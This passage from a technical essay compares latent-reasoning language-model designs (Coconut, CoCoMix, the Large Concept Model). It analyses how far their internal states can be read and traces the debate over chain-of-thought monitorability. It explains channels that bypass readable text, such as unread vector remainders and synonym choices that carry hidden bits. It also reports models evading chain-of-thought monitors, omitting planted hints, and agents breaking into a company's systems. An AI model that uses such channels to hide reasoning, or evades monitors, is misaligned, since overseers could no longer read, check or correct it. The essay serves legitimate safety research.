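| 1.38 billion | 18.6 / 48.7% | 18.5 / 49.1% | 18.1 / 49.7% |

CoCoMix has the best result in every row, but at 69 million parameters distillation does almost as well. At 386 million, most of the perplexity gap between CoCoMix and the ordinary model comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where CoCoMix scored 19.3 and the ordinary model 26.3.

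In a longer run of 200 billion tokens, the 1.38-billion-parameter CoCoMix reached the ordinary model's perplexity after about 43 billion fewer tokens, which is the 21.5% saving in training text that the paper highlights. But the inserted vectors double the number of positions in 18 of the 24 layers, so each training token takes well over one and a half times as much computation, and the shorter run probably needs more computation in total.

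Tack and colleagues also looked at *W*, the matrix that compresses the concepts. In the 386-million-parameter model, 5.8% of the concepts, around 1,900, had almost no weight, and a reader could safely skip them. Tack and colleagues conclude that the model learned to ignore unhelpful concepts from a weaker teacher. But training adjusts a concept's weights only when the concept reaches the top 32, and weight decay shrinks the weights of the others, so in a long enough run some concepts could have lost their weight simply because the model hardly ever predicted them.

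### A dictionary from a smaller model

Each label describes something that mattered in GPT-2's computation. The largest CoCoMix model has 11 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and the dictionary has no entries for anything that only the larger model learned. Tack and colleagues present the use of a small model's concepts as a strength, because they still improved a larger one. But the labels describe the new model's state in the terms of an older, weaker model, and they may describe it worst where the new model is most capable.

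The equations also show that the concept list can omit information the model uses. The model computes *z* from *h* and the inserted vector *ĉ* from *z*, so *ĉ* contains nothing that was not already in *h*, and the later layers receive *h* in full. A model could therefore compute something from *h* that no concept describes, much as a fine-tuned Coconut can answer logic puzzles without its thoughts. Nothing in the loss discourages this. The pause-token result shows that the inserted vector helps, but not how much the trained model depends on it. Measuring that would require replacing the vector with an average one and recording the drop in performance, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe did with continuous thoughts. Tack and colleagues don't report such a test.

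### Topics rather than steps

Five of the six concepts that Tack and colleagues name are subjects or kinds of text, and the sixth is a tone. None is a reasoning step, such as adding two numbers or rejecting an option. Six examples are too few to characterise the autoencoder's dictionary, but Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, they argue that sparsity favours simple cues over the varied activity that accompanies them.

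Ma and colleagues model a hidden state during reasoning as a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", plus a second part spread thinly over many directions, because people and models can phrase the same reasoning in many ways. A common form of SAE subtracts a fixed amount from every feature and drops whatever falls below zero. Suppose the cue has strength 1, the second part has a total strength of 1 spread over 100 directions, and the SAE subtracts 0.3. The SAE keeps the cue at 0.7. The other directions typically have a strength of about 0.1 each, since their squares add up to 1, so the SAE drops nearly all of them, though together they were as strong as the cue. The paper proves a similar result for top-K SAEs, the kind CoCoMix uses.

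They then tested apparent reasoning features, taking the 100 that best separated reasoning text from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. When they added a few of each feature's most strongly activating tokens to text without reasoning, 45% to 90% of the features activated, depending on the combination. For the remaining features, a language model wrote passages without reasoning that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. None of the features met the paper's definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

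Ma and colleagues' strict definition rejects any feature that responds to surface wording, even if the model uses that wording when it reasons, and they acknowledge that cues and reasoning often go together. They also searched only for single features, so a combination of several could still track a reasoning step. Their result doesn't rule out useful concepts in CoCoMix, but someone trying to follow an argument through the predicted concepts would probably see its subject matter and some of its connecting words.

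### How far to trust the features and their labels

A dictionary is useful only if its entries are real features of the model and their labels are accurate. Research in 2025 and 2026 has raised doubts about both.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. When the SAEs had 131,000 features and were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both. Top-K SAEs varied more between runs than an older type. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but not a list of the features that the model "truly" uses. If Tack and colleagues had used another training run of the same SAE, CoCoMix might have learned to predict a largely different set of concepts.

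Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new run, and found that the stable ones contributed most to rebuilding hidden states and predicting text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms. Groups of unstable features still spanned the same directions across runs, even when the SAEs divided those directions differently. This is encouraging for CoCoMix because the attribution score picks concepts by their influence on the next word and may therefore pick mostly stable ones, though nobody appears to have checked.

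*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of SAE on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the data. The top-K kind, which CoCoMix uses, did best. It recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, but only 43% in the more realistic uneven data, where it missed most of the rarer ones.

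They also trained SAEs on real language models with half of each SAE held at or near random values. These SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), finding known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72). Successful steering is the main evidence for CoCoMix's readability, and the editing result shows that partly random features can pass a similar test. However, the baselines were not entirely random, and an encoder that learns when to activate a random direction may still be a real detector. A stricter control for CoCoMix would be to train it on concepts from one of these half-random SAEs and measure how much of the gain remains.

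Labels add a further source of error. *DECODE* (2026) calls manual inspection infeasible for SAEs with between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and CoCoMix's SAE falls in that range. Usually, one language model instead writes a label from examples of text that activates a feature, and another uses the label to predict whether the feature will be active on new text. In *C²R* (2026), which describes a method for training SAEs, GPT-5-mini made the predictions and matched human annotators in 97.3% of cases, with a correlation of 0.74. Agreement could be this high despite the lower correlation if the feature was plainly inactive in most cases.

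Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated this kind of label scoring five times on one SAE and got quite stable results, with an average of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. Two scores have to differ by about 0.016 before the difference means much, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison is probably real, but small. Chanin could not check whether high scores correspond to true features, because the only data with known features is artificial and contains no language to label. Two other common measures of SAE quality failed outright, with scores that fell at some settings as the SAE trained longer.

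Even accurate labels can mislead when a reader takes one feature for a whole concept. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) lists splitting and absorption among the known problems of larger SAEs. In splitting, several features share one concept. In absorption, a general feature stays inactive in some cases it should cover because a more specific feature has taken them over. *DECODE* describes a worse form of splitting, in which the boundary between features is arbitrary. Two features might each respond to a random half of mathematical terms, and each would look clean when examined alone. Someone watching only one of them in CoCoMix would miss half the cases where the model was thinking about mathematics.

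### Later models trained to predict concepts

Some later designs kept the concept prediction but dropped the readable dictionary. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes ConceptLM, which sorts its own hidden states into a fixed set of codes, each covering several tokens. The model predicts a code and uses it to guide the next few words. This approach removes the dependence on a smaller teacher and improved results on 13 benchmarks. The Intern-NCP Team's *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) continues it at a larger scale. Both papers present concepts as a way to train stronger models, and the codes a model learns have no labels unless someone works them out.

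Guide Labs defined concept labels before learning features for its model Steerling-8B. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They extracted free-form tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 named concepts, and trained a classifier to mark which concepts appear in each passage of the training text. Steerling then learned to predict those concepts. This avoids dependence on SAE seeds and on labels written after the fact, but the concepts still mostly describe content and tone, and they mark a passage rather than a step.

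Steerling also gives its concepts a stronger position than CoCoMix does. CoCoMix inserts a concept vector beside the hidden state, whereas Steerling replaces its final hidden state with a sum:

new state = (labelled concepts) + (unlabelled concepts) + (remainder)

The model's score for each possible next token splits exactly into contributions from labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder. The unlabelled concepts are features the model learns itself, three times as many as the labelled ones, and the remainder is what neither set captures. The split applies only at the top of the network, so it shows which concepts raised a word's score but not how earlier layers produced those concepts.

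Madsen and colleagues report that concepts, labelled and unlabelled together, account for 0.876 of the model's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result would be 0.875 if labelled concepts contributed 6 units, unlabelled ones 1 and the remainder 1, and also if labelled concepts contributed 1 and unlabelled ones 6. The measure therefore doesn't show how much of a prediction a person could put into words.

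Human testing of the labels was small in scale. Nine annotators looked at the words most typical of 100 concepts, and judged the concept recognisable in 55% of their responses and incoherent in 17%. For 34 concepts, annotators who didn't know where each label came from rated the automatic labels at 3.98 out of 5 and labels written by other people at 3.50. CoCoMix has no comparable check.

Steering CoCoMix was harder than its design suggests. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts never became active however strongly the researchers steered toward them, because pretraining had not included steering. The researchers added short phases of steering practice during a further 150 billion tokens of training, which raised the average score for expressing the chosen concept from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. Text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06, still well below the 1.59 the earlier checkpoint reached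 when the researchers simply named the concept in its prompt.

Steerling scored about 10% lower than the average of six open models of similar size, all of which used at least twice as much computation. Madsen and colleagues also compared it with a version that had no remainder, so every prediction had to go through the concepts. That version lost so much capability that they kept the remainder.

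## What each design exposes and what bypasses the readable channel

Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku. The problem is to find how long she spent on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. Dilgren and Wiegreffe published a reading of the intermediate states of Coconut on GPT-2 for this problem. The Large Concept Model and CoCoMix papers don't test such problems, so the readings below for those two models are illustrations based on how the models work. They assume that both models had learned to write out solutions, the Large Concept Model a sentence at a time and CoCoMix a token at a time.

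### One problem in three designs

| Stage | Large Concept Model (illustration) | Coconut (published reading) | CoCoMix (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Three vectors, which decode to close paraphrases of its three sentences | Nothing yet | 32 concept numbers for every token |
| 10 × 3 = 30 | "She spent 30 minutes on crosswords." | 3 and 10 in the first thought, 30 at the top of the second | The written token "30", with 32 concept numbers |
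| 5 × 8 = 40 | "She spent 40 minutes on sudokus." | 5 and 8 in the fourth thought, 40 at the top of the fifth | The written token "40", with 32 concept numbers |
| 30 + 40 = 70 | "In total she spent 70 minutes." | 30 in the sixth thought, then the answer, 70 | The written token "70", with 32 concept numbers |

The Coconut column omits many irrelevant tokens. In four of the six thoughts, the highest-scoring token isn't a number but a marker, three times the one that comes before an answer and once the one that ends a text. Someone who printed only the top token of each thought would see 30 and 40 and have to guess where they came from. The ten-token lists include 3, 10, 5 and 8, but also −20, 44 and 332, which aren't part of the solution.

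The Large Concept Model would be the easiest to follow if it wrote out the steps. But it could also work out 30 and 40 inside its transformer and go straight to "She spent 70 minutes on puzzles".

CoCoMix would write the solution in ordinary text. The concept lists might also show that the passage is about games or durations, but the closest of the six concepts that Tack and colleagues label is the one for years and months. The question has 39 words, so the concept lists for the question alone would have at least 1,248 entries.

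The designs also differ in how much computation happens between readings. When GPT-2 writes out a solution, it runs 12 layers per token, so any calculation that needs more than 12 sequential layers has to pass through a written token. Coconut with six thoughts runs the network seven times before its first word, or 84 sequential layers, with a partial reading available after every 12.

In the 7-billion-parameter Large Concept Model, 5 layers process the earlier sentences, then 14 more run about 40 times to remove the noise from each new sentence vector, for a total of about 565 layers in sequence. The transformer continues from that vector, so a long calculation never has to pass through text. The larger CoCoMix models run 24 layers per token, like an ordinary model of that depth. But the concept list comes from layer 6, so it can't include anything that the 18 layers after it work out.

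### How many bits each channel could carry

A channel with *N* distinguishable states carries at most log₂ *N* bits. The figures below assume 32-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the first two would halve.

| Channel | Calculation | Most it could carry |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence vector of 1,024 numbers | 1,024 × 32 | 32,768 bits |
| GPT-2 hidden state of 768 numbers | 768 × 32 | 24,576 bits |
| One token from GPT-2's vocabulary | log₂ 50,257 | 15.6 bits |
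| 200 characters, any of 95 printable ones | 200 × log₂ 95 | 1,314 bits |
| 200 characters of ordinary English | 200 × 1 to 2 | 200–400 bits |
| CoCoMix's choice of 32 concepts from 32,768 | log₂ of the number of possible sets | 362 bits |
| The same 32 concepts with their scores | 362 + 32 × 32 | 1,386 bits |

The number of possible sets in the sixth row is 32,768 × 32,767 × … × 32,737, divided by 32! because the order of the concepts doesn't matter. Since 32,768 is 2¹⁵, the numerator contributes almost exactly 32 × 15 = 480 bits, and dividing by 32! removes about 118. The range for ordinary English is based on good compression, which uses the predictability of the text to reduce it to one or two bits per character.

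By this count, a continuous thought could carry about 1,570 times as much information as a token. Coconut's six thoughts have room for 147,456 bits, while the written solutions that Hao and colleagues measured on GSM8k average 25 tokens, which have room for about 390 bits. A readout of ten ranked tokens can carry at most 156 bits, or 0.6% of one thought's capacity.

### Why capacity is only an upper bound

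Most of those bits are the trailing digits of numbers, and a network is unlikely to depend on them. Suppose it can rely on each number only up to a random error a third as large as the number's normal spread. A standard formula from information theory then gives each number

½ log₂(1 + 9) ≈ 1.66 bits

where 9 is the ratio of the number's variance to the error's. A continuous thought would then carry about 1,280 bits, and a sentence vector about 1,700. Even these figures treat every number in the vector as independent. If real SONAR vectors effectively vary along only 197 dimensions, as Landau and colleagues estimated, the sentence vector's figure falls to about 330 bits, which is within the range for an ordinary English sentence. The error of one third is an arbitrary choice, and a vector that the transformer predicts need not stay within those 197 dimensions.

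Barrault and colleagues replaced a SONAR vector with 64 codebook choices, which take 64 × 13 = 832 bits, about 2.5% of the vector's raw capacity. These gave around 70% of the usual round-trip score, a rough indication of how much of the vector the decoder needs. They say that SONAR's training did not prepare its vectors for this kind of compression, so a better scheme could probably reach the same score with fewer bits.

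Capacity is also useful only if the network has learned to use it. Training must reward some layers for writing the information and later layers for reading it. Fine-tuned Coconut models have the same 147,456 bits available on logic puzzles as on arithmetic, yet they hardly depend on their thoughts when solving the puzzles. In principle, Coconut's thoughts contain no information beyond what is in the question, because the model computes them from the question without any randomness. They can only hold the results of work already done on the question, which are useful but limited to what the model had time to compute.

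The Large Concept Model starts each new sentence from random numbers, so the decoded text is not enough to reconstruct a run. A reader also needs the run's saved vectors or the random numbers that produced them. For an ordinary model or CoCoMix, the text and the parameters are enough to recompute every hidden state.

A low capacity is not reassuring either, because passing on a planted hint to a four-option question takes only 2 bits, and every channel in the table can carry many times that.

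### What escapes each readout

In the Large Concept Model, the part that escapes is whatever the decoder drops. If *D* is SONAR's decoder, *E* its encoder and *v* a predicted vector, then

*v* = *E*(*D*(*v*)) + remainder

A reader sees only *D*(*v*), but the transformer receives all of *v*. Qiu and colleagues' comparison of video vectors with decoded captions suggests that the information missing from *D*(*v*) can affect what the model writes.

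The remainder is a wide unread channel, but training puts little pressure on the Large Concept Model to use it to pass information to itself. The earlier sentences the model sees in training are always vectors of real text, even when it predicts every sentence of a document at once, so the error signal from a later sentence never runs back through its earlier predictions. In Coconut's training, the error signal runs back through the whole chain of thoughts. Further training the Large Concept Model on its own predictions could add this pressure.

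In Coconut, nearly everything in a thought lies outside its ten top tokens. The output matrix has one row of 768 numbers per token, so a thought can shift in 758 independent directions without changing any of the ten scores, and the list stays the same as long as no other token overtakes one of the ten. Dilgren and Wiegreffe stopped at ten because, for three of their four models, ten tokens had at least 90% of the probability on the median validation problem. CODI on Llama would have needed 5,000 tokens to reach the same share. Covering 90% of the probability doesn't mean covering 90% of the thought, because softmax exaggerates differences between scores. A token that scores 5 points below another gets less than 1% of its probability, although the thought may point almost as strongly towards both.

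The full set of scores would almost certainly be enough to reconstruct the thought exactly, because the matrix has 50,257 rows for 768 unknowns. But nobody knows what most of the thought means.

The model can also bypass the thoughts by attending directly to the question, as it seems to do on logic puzzles. It can attend to the lower-layer states at each thought's position too, and projecting the final layer doesn't reveal those states.

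CoCoMix has the clearest bypass because the hidden state continues in full alongside the concept vector. In the 386-million-parameter model, the hidden state has 1,024 numbers, or 32,768 bits, while the concept list has at most 1,386 bits. Tack and colleagues also tried adding the concept vector to the hidden state instead of inserting it as a separate position. This worked less well, and it would not have removed the bypass because the sum still includes the original state.

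### Sending every step through text

The most direct remedy would be to make the model turn each intermediate state into words and continue from the words alone.

For the Large Concept Model, this means decoding each predicted vector and encoding the sentence again, as SentenceVAE already has to do. The remainder would be discarded at every step. This would take little extra computation, because users need the decoded text anyway and the only addition is one run of SONAR's encoder per sentence. It could reduce accuracy, because decoding errors would enter the model's next input and numbers are among the most fragile content, but readers could at least see the mistakes. Suppose the 30 in Carmen's problem decodes as 80. A model that continues from the vector might still conclude with 70, which doesn't follow from the sentences a reader sees. A model that continues from the text would probably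 add 80 and 40 and answer 120, which is wrong but easy to trace to the 80.

Nobody has measured that cost on the Large Concept Model. In Hwang and colleagues' experiment with a smaller GPT-2 model, going through text helped in half the comparisons and hurt in the other half.

For Coconut, the change would mean returning to written reasoning. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, a 2025 paper, defines Coconut mathematically as a recursion that turns scores into a token only after the last step, whereas an ordinary chain of thought does so after every step. Replacing each thought with its top token in an already trained model would be a poor way to make the change. On Carmen's problem, the first, fourth and sixth thoughts would all become the answer marker, and the 3, 10, 5 and 8 would be lost.

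The disadvantage of written reasoning is mostly running time. On GSM8k it took about three times as many tokens as Coconut but solved more problems. Hao and colleagues also trained models to skip the first few written steps. Accuracy fell quickly when nothing replaced the steps and much more slowly when continuous thoughts did. Continuous thoughts are therefore a good way to shorten the reasoning, but on arithmetic, a model does better with words if it can use the extra tokens. During training, however, Coconut needs a separate sequential pass for each thought, whereas a model can learn from a complete written solution in a single pass.

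Reasoning in text might be less efficient on problems where it helps to keep several possibilities open. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite theoretical work showing that latent reasoning can in principle solve some problems, such as finding which points of a graph are reachable, more efficiently than written reasoning. They add that nobody had established to what extent current models do this in practice.

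CoCoMix already writes a token at every step, so requiring it to write text would not close any further bypass. The equivalent restriction for CoCoMix would be to pass only the concept vector to the later layers. Guide Labs tried something similar with Steerling but gave it up because the model lost too much capability.

Even where text replaces the vectors, information can still bypass the readable channel. If a sentence has ten places where either of two synonyms would do, the choices between them can carry 10 bits, while picking out one of four options takes only 2. A model can also write a legible chain of thought that leaves out the hint it relied on.

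### The four tests side by side

A limited search found no study that runs all three designs on the same task, and the three papers have no benchmark in common. Hao and colleagues list the Large Concept Model among other approaches to latent reasoning. Tack and colleagues cite both earlier designs but compare CoCoMix only with ordinary training, distillation and pause tokens. The formal comparison of written and latent thought covers Coconut, but it is about what each kind of reasoning can compute, not whether a person can read it.

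The table below therefore combines results from different models and tasks. The words in brackets give the grade of evidence. "By design" means the claim follows from how the model works, "measured" means someone tested it over many cases, "stand-in" means the test used a related model, and "examples" means the evidence is a few chosen outputs.

| | Decodability | Fidelity | Causal use | Coverage |
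|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Concept Model | Every predicted vector becomes a sentence (by design) | Close paraphrase for real sentences (measured); unclear for predicted vectors, because the published distances give only a minimum error | The next step uses the vector (by design); the words alone might or might not do (stand-in) | Misses whatever the decoder drops (by design); how much is unknown |
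| Coconut | Numbers often, operators rarely (measured) | Matches a valid solution for most correct arithmetic answers, but a model without the loop also shows correct intermediate values (measured) | Clear on arithmetic, close to none on logic puzzles (measured) | Misses most of each thought (by design); no test with a planted cause |
| CoCoMix | 32 concept numbers per token (by design); six published labels (examples) | The list fixes the inserted vector exactly (by design); nobody has checked the labels | Concepts improve training (measured); steering changes the text (examples); no removal test on a trained model | Misses the hidden state that runs alongside (by design); how much the model relies on it is unknown |
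| Written chain of thought | Already in words (by design) | The model receives the same tokens as the reader (by design); they may mean something else to it (examples) | Depends heavily on the task (measured) | Omits planted hints almost never or most of the time, depending on the model, hint and scorer (measured) |

In the coverage column, only written reasoning has measured failures, but it is also the only row that researchers have tested with planted hints. The designs in the other three rows guarantee that something bypasses the readable channel, but nobody has measured how often this matters.

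A planted-hint test would be straightforward to run on Coconut. An experimenter could add a wrong subtotal to an arithmetic question, keep the problems where the model's answer changes to match, and check whether the subtotal appears in the projected thoughts. In CoCoMix, the experimenter would look for a concept that marks the hint, after someone had labeled the concepts. The Large Concept Model would need training on question answering with written steps before the test made sense.

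## The dispute over giving up written reasoning

Developers oversee AI agents partly by reading the reasoning that agents write before they act. A model that reasons in vectors would give developers less to read, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some want developers to avoid such models, while others expect written reasoning to lose its value whatever developers do.

### Why text can be monitored

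In July 2025, 41 researchers, one of them from Meta, argued for keeping reasoning in text in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They propose that an automated monitor read a model's chain of thought and flag anything suspicious, so that developers can block or review the action.

They argue that any calculation that needs more sequential steps than a transformer's layers allow has to pass through written tokens, so some of it must appear in the text. They also argue that a model learns its words by predicting human writing, so by default it uses them roughly as people do. On hard enough tasks, then, a model has to write down some of its reasoning, and people can usually understand it.

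They don't claim that monitoring makes a model safe. The incriminating reasoning might stay inside the layers, some harmful actions might not require written reasoning, and a model that expects monitoring might obscure what it writes. They recommend monitoring alongside other safety methods.

The architectural argument also applies to Coconut, whose long calculations have to pass through its continuous thoughts. The argument about language doesn't apply, because the model didn't learn from human text what a direction in a 768-number vector should mean. Coconut's training also sends the error signal back through every thought, which can shift a thought's meaning towards whatever helps the answer. In ordinary training, that signal stops at each written token because it can't pass through the step of picking a token.

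Korbak and colleagues cite Coconut as an example of designs that "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts". They want developers to consider the loss of written reasoning before adopting such a design, and to explain the decision in the model's system card (the safety report published with a release). They also ask researchers to study whether hybrid designs could keep part of the reasoning visible.

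*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also lists latent reasoning among the threats to monitorability, and provides a prompt that lets any capable language model grade a chain of thought for legibility and coverage. The grader needs text, so for Coconut it could only grade a readout of the latent states, and a good grade wouldn't show that the readout was accurate.

### How much reasoning each design hides

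Latent reasoning is a matter of degree, since every transformer computes something between tokens. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to count it, building on a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind. The measure is the longest chain of sequential operations that never passes through text of the kind the model learned in pretraining. For one pass through a standard transformer, it is roughly:

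depth = layers × (4 × log₂ of hidden state size + log₂ of sequence length + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. For the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers, 768 numbers per hidden state and 1,024 tokens of context, that gives 12 × (40 + 10 + 17) = 804.

For a Coconut-style model, Redwood Research multiplies the depth of one pass by the number of latent steps. The table uses the same formula for Meta's three designs, with a context of 1,024 tokens, or 128 sentences for the Large Concept Model.

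| Model | Layers in sequence without passing through text | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with written reasoning | 12 | 800 |
| CoCoMix, 386 million parameters | 24 | 1,600 |
| Coconut on GPT-2, six thoughts | 84 | 5,600 |
| Large Concept Model, 7 billion parameters | 565 per sentence | 40,000 per sentence |

Redwood Research estimates that no open-source model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000. Coconut as published is shallower than the deepest of those models because it is built on GPT-2, which is small. The worry is about scaling up, since a model with a depth of 17,000 per pass and 1,000 latent steps would reach 17 million.

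The Large Concept Model exceeds that maximum within a single sentence, and its depth grows with each one after that. Decoding the sentences for a reader doesn't reduce that depth, because the transformer continues from the vectors. CoCoMix hardly differs in depth from an ordinary model, since it picks a token after every pass. The objection to giving up written reasoning therefore applies much more to the Large Concept Model and Coconut than to CoCoMix.

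Depth measures how much reasoning a model could hide, whether or not it does. By design, the measure doesn't change if training turns a written chain of thought into gibberish. Its advantage is that a developer can calculate it before training begins.

### The fear that oversight by reading will end

Six weeks after the Coconut paper appeared, Biddulph (2025) warned in *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* that Coconut could make the problem of faithful written reasoning obsolete, "and not in a good way". He noted that it improved accuracy on only two artificial logic tasks. But he worried that if its savings in reasoning steps held up in large models, companies would have an incentive to give up written reasoning, because those that kept it would be at a disadvantage.

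He also doubted that people could translate the thoughts back into words once the tasks became complex. Some human reasoning is hard to put into words too, such as when a mathematician rotates a shape in their head. Describing one such thought in full might take thousands of tokens.

Biddulph conceded that Coconut is "not the literal worst for interpretability", because it learns from human solutions and can switch to English partway through. But he pointed out that a scheming model could probably tell when it was writing in English and tidy up its reasoning for the reader. Hao and colleagues' early-stopping probe has a similar weakness, even if the model isn't scheming.

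He preferred that laboratories not use continuous thoughts. He considered laws requiring interpretable reasoning but thought they would be hard to enforce, since a model could learn to produce plausible explanations unrelated to its decisions. He was reluctant to work on making Coconut more readable because that might encourage companies to adopt it.

Commenters were less sure that the threat was real. One guessed that this kind of reasoning, which researchers nickname "neuralese", is hard to get working. Another said they had found no replication of Coconut. Dilgren and Wiegreffe have since reproduced its results on GPT-2, but the gains shrink in larger models. The commercial pressure that Biddulph feared has therefore not come from Coconut itself.

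### The case for compact vectors

*Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?* defends the opposite view, though its author puts the chance that its main claim is false at about 80%. It argues that written reasoning will become uninformative as models grow, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answers, so training the answers also changes the reasoning. This training should affect latent thoughts less, it argues, because they look so unlike answers. A latent thought also packs a whole idea into one vector, which should be easier to read with a good interpretability tool than a string of degenerate tokens that all depend on each other.

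The prediction about written reasoning is the most plausible part. Korbak and colleagues also worry about the same indirect pressure, along with heavier reinforcement learning and direct training on the chain of thought.

The claim about training pressure is weaker. The author admits in the post that Coconut uses one set of weights for its thoughts and its answers, and suggests giving the two separate weights in the last few layers. Even with separate weights, the thoughts would come under a different pressure, because the answer's error signal reaches them directly and nothing rewards them for staying close to human concepts.

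The experiments on Coconut and CODI mostly contradict the idea that each vector holds one self-contained thought. On arithmetic, a single calculation could spread over several thoughts, and transplanting one thought had much less effect than transplanting all of them. The thoughts depend on each other much as written tokens do. The Large Concept Model comes closer to this idea because it uses one vector per sentence, though a fluent decoded sentence can still misrepresent its vector.

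The tools for reading latent thoughts are also not ready. The post expresses hope that activation oracles could put these thoughts into words, but the one informal attempt on CODI produced coherent descriptions that were mostly wrong.

A reply to the post points out that even a model that reasons in text does most of its computation between layers, where nobody can read it. That is a good reason to develop better tools for reading hidden states, but it doesn't make removing the text any better, since those tools could use the text as a check. Even if written reasoning does decay, it follows at most that people will need to read vectors anyway.

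### Written reasoning in late 2026

On 3 September 2026, the day it released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes there. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on the system card, Astra succeeded in controlling its chain of thought 60.9% of the time in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol. The system card describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

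OpenAI says the worrying findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade its monitors. The researchers saw no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

The cause is in dispute. Two days before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", meaning it runs some of its layers more than once before it picks a token. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher and one of the 41 authors, said that if this was true it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the authors, replied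 that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Pachocki blames other changes for the decline. He says models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. Tomek Korbak, who had joined OpenAI since the 2025 paper, likewise attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that this explains the whole drop, because it was larger than the trend in capabilities would suggest. Redwood Research says the cause is unclear but the public evidence is consistent with depth contributing significantly. It estimates that even doubling depth would equal years of ordinary growth.

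Outside tests suggest that Astra can do more reasoning without writing it down, but they don't show why. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra can solve maths problems that take people about 30 minutes with no chain of thought, but warned that the model may have seen some of the problems in training. In an informal test with chains of simple arithmetic, Astra could handle about four times as many steps as Sol and seven times as many as GPT-4 without writing anything. If Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, the difference in depth would not obviously explain the sevenfold gain, but better training could.

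The trend seems to be continuing. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, describes it as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Monitors that see the model's actions as well as its reasoning could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

These results make written reasoning a less reliable baseline for judging Meta's designs. The tests with planted hints used older or openly available models, so their rates may overstate how often the newest commercial models mention the hints. The results can't be combined into one figure, because OpenAI measures how often a monitor catches misbehaviour, while the hint studies measure how often a model mentions a cause of its answer.

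But a worse baseline doesn't make the vectors more readable. If Astra writes less because it does more within each pass, a version of Coconut built on an equally capable model would have the same problem and would also lose the written reasoning. Imperfect chains of thought also remain useful. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened. With a Coconut-style model, they would instead have had a list of likely tokens for each thought.

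Several people on both sides of the September argument want a shared limit. Korbak called for laboratories to commit to never training a frontier-scale model with unmonitorable reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and another of the 41 authors, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*). In its system card, OpenAI promises not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new evidence of alignment, but it doesn't say where the limit is.

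Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three authors of the 2025 paper. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, they had been raising concerns about monitorability. OpenAI denies that this was the reason and accuses them of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute.

### Whether any deployed model reasons in vectors

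No widely deployed model is publicly known to reason as Coconut does, by feeding its final hidden state back in place of a word. Astra comes closest among major products, but some coverage overstated the resemblance. A looped model still picks a token after its last loop, so it can write a full chain of thought. Kahn writes that its only natural-language output is its final answer, which would be true of Coconut but not of a looped model. Kahn's article also reports OpenAI's assurance that Astra's reasoning stays legible.

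Raschka plays down Astra's novelty by comparing it with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs the same 22 layers twice, so it behaves like a 44-layer model but has half the weights. On that view, two loops hide no more reasoning than a deeper ordinary network would. The remaining worry is that a developer can add loops far more easily than layers.

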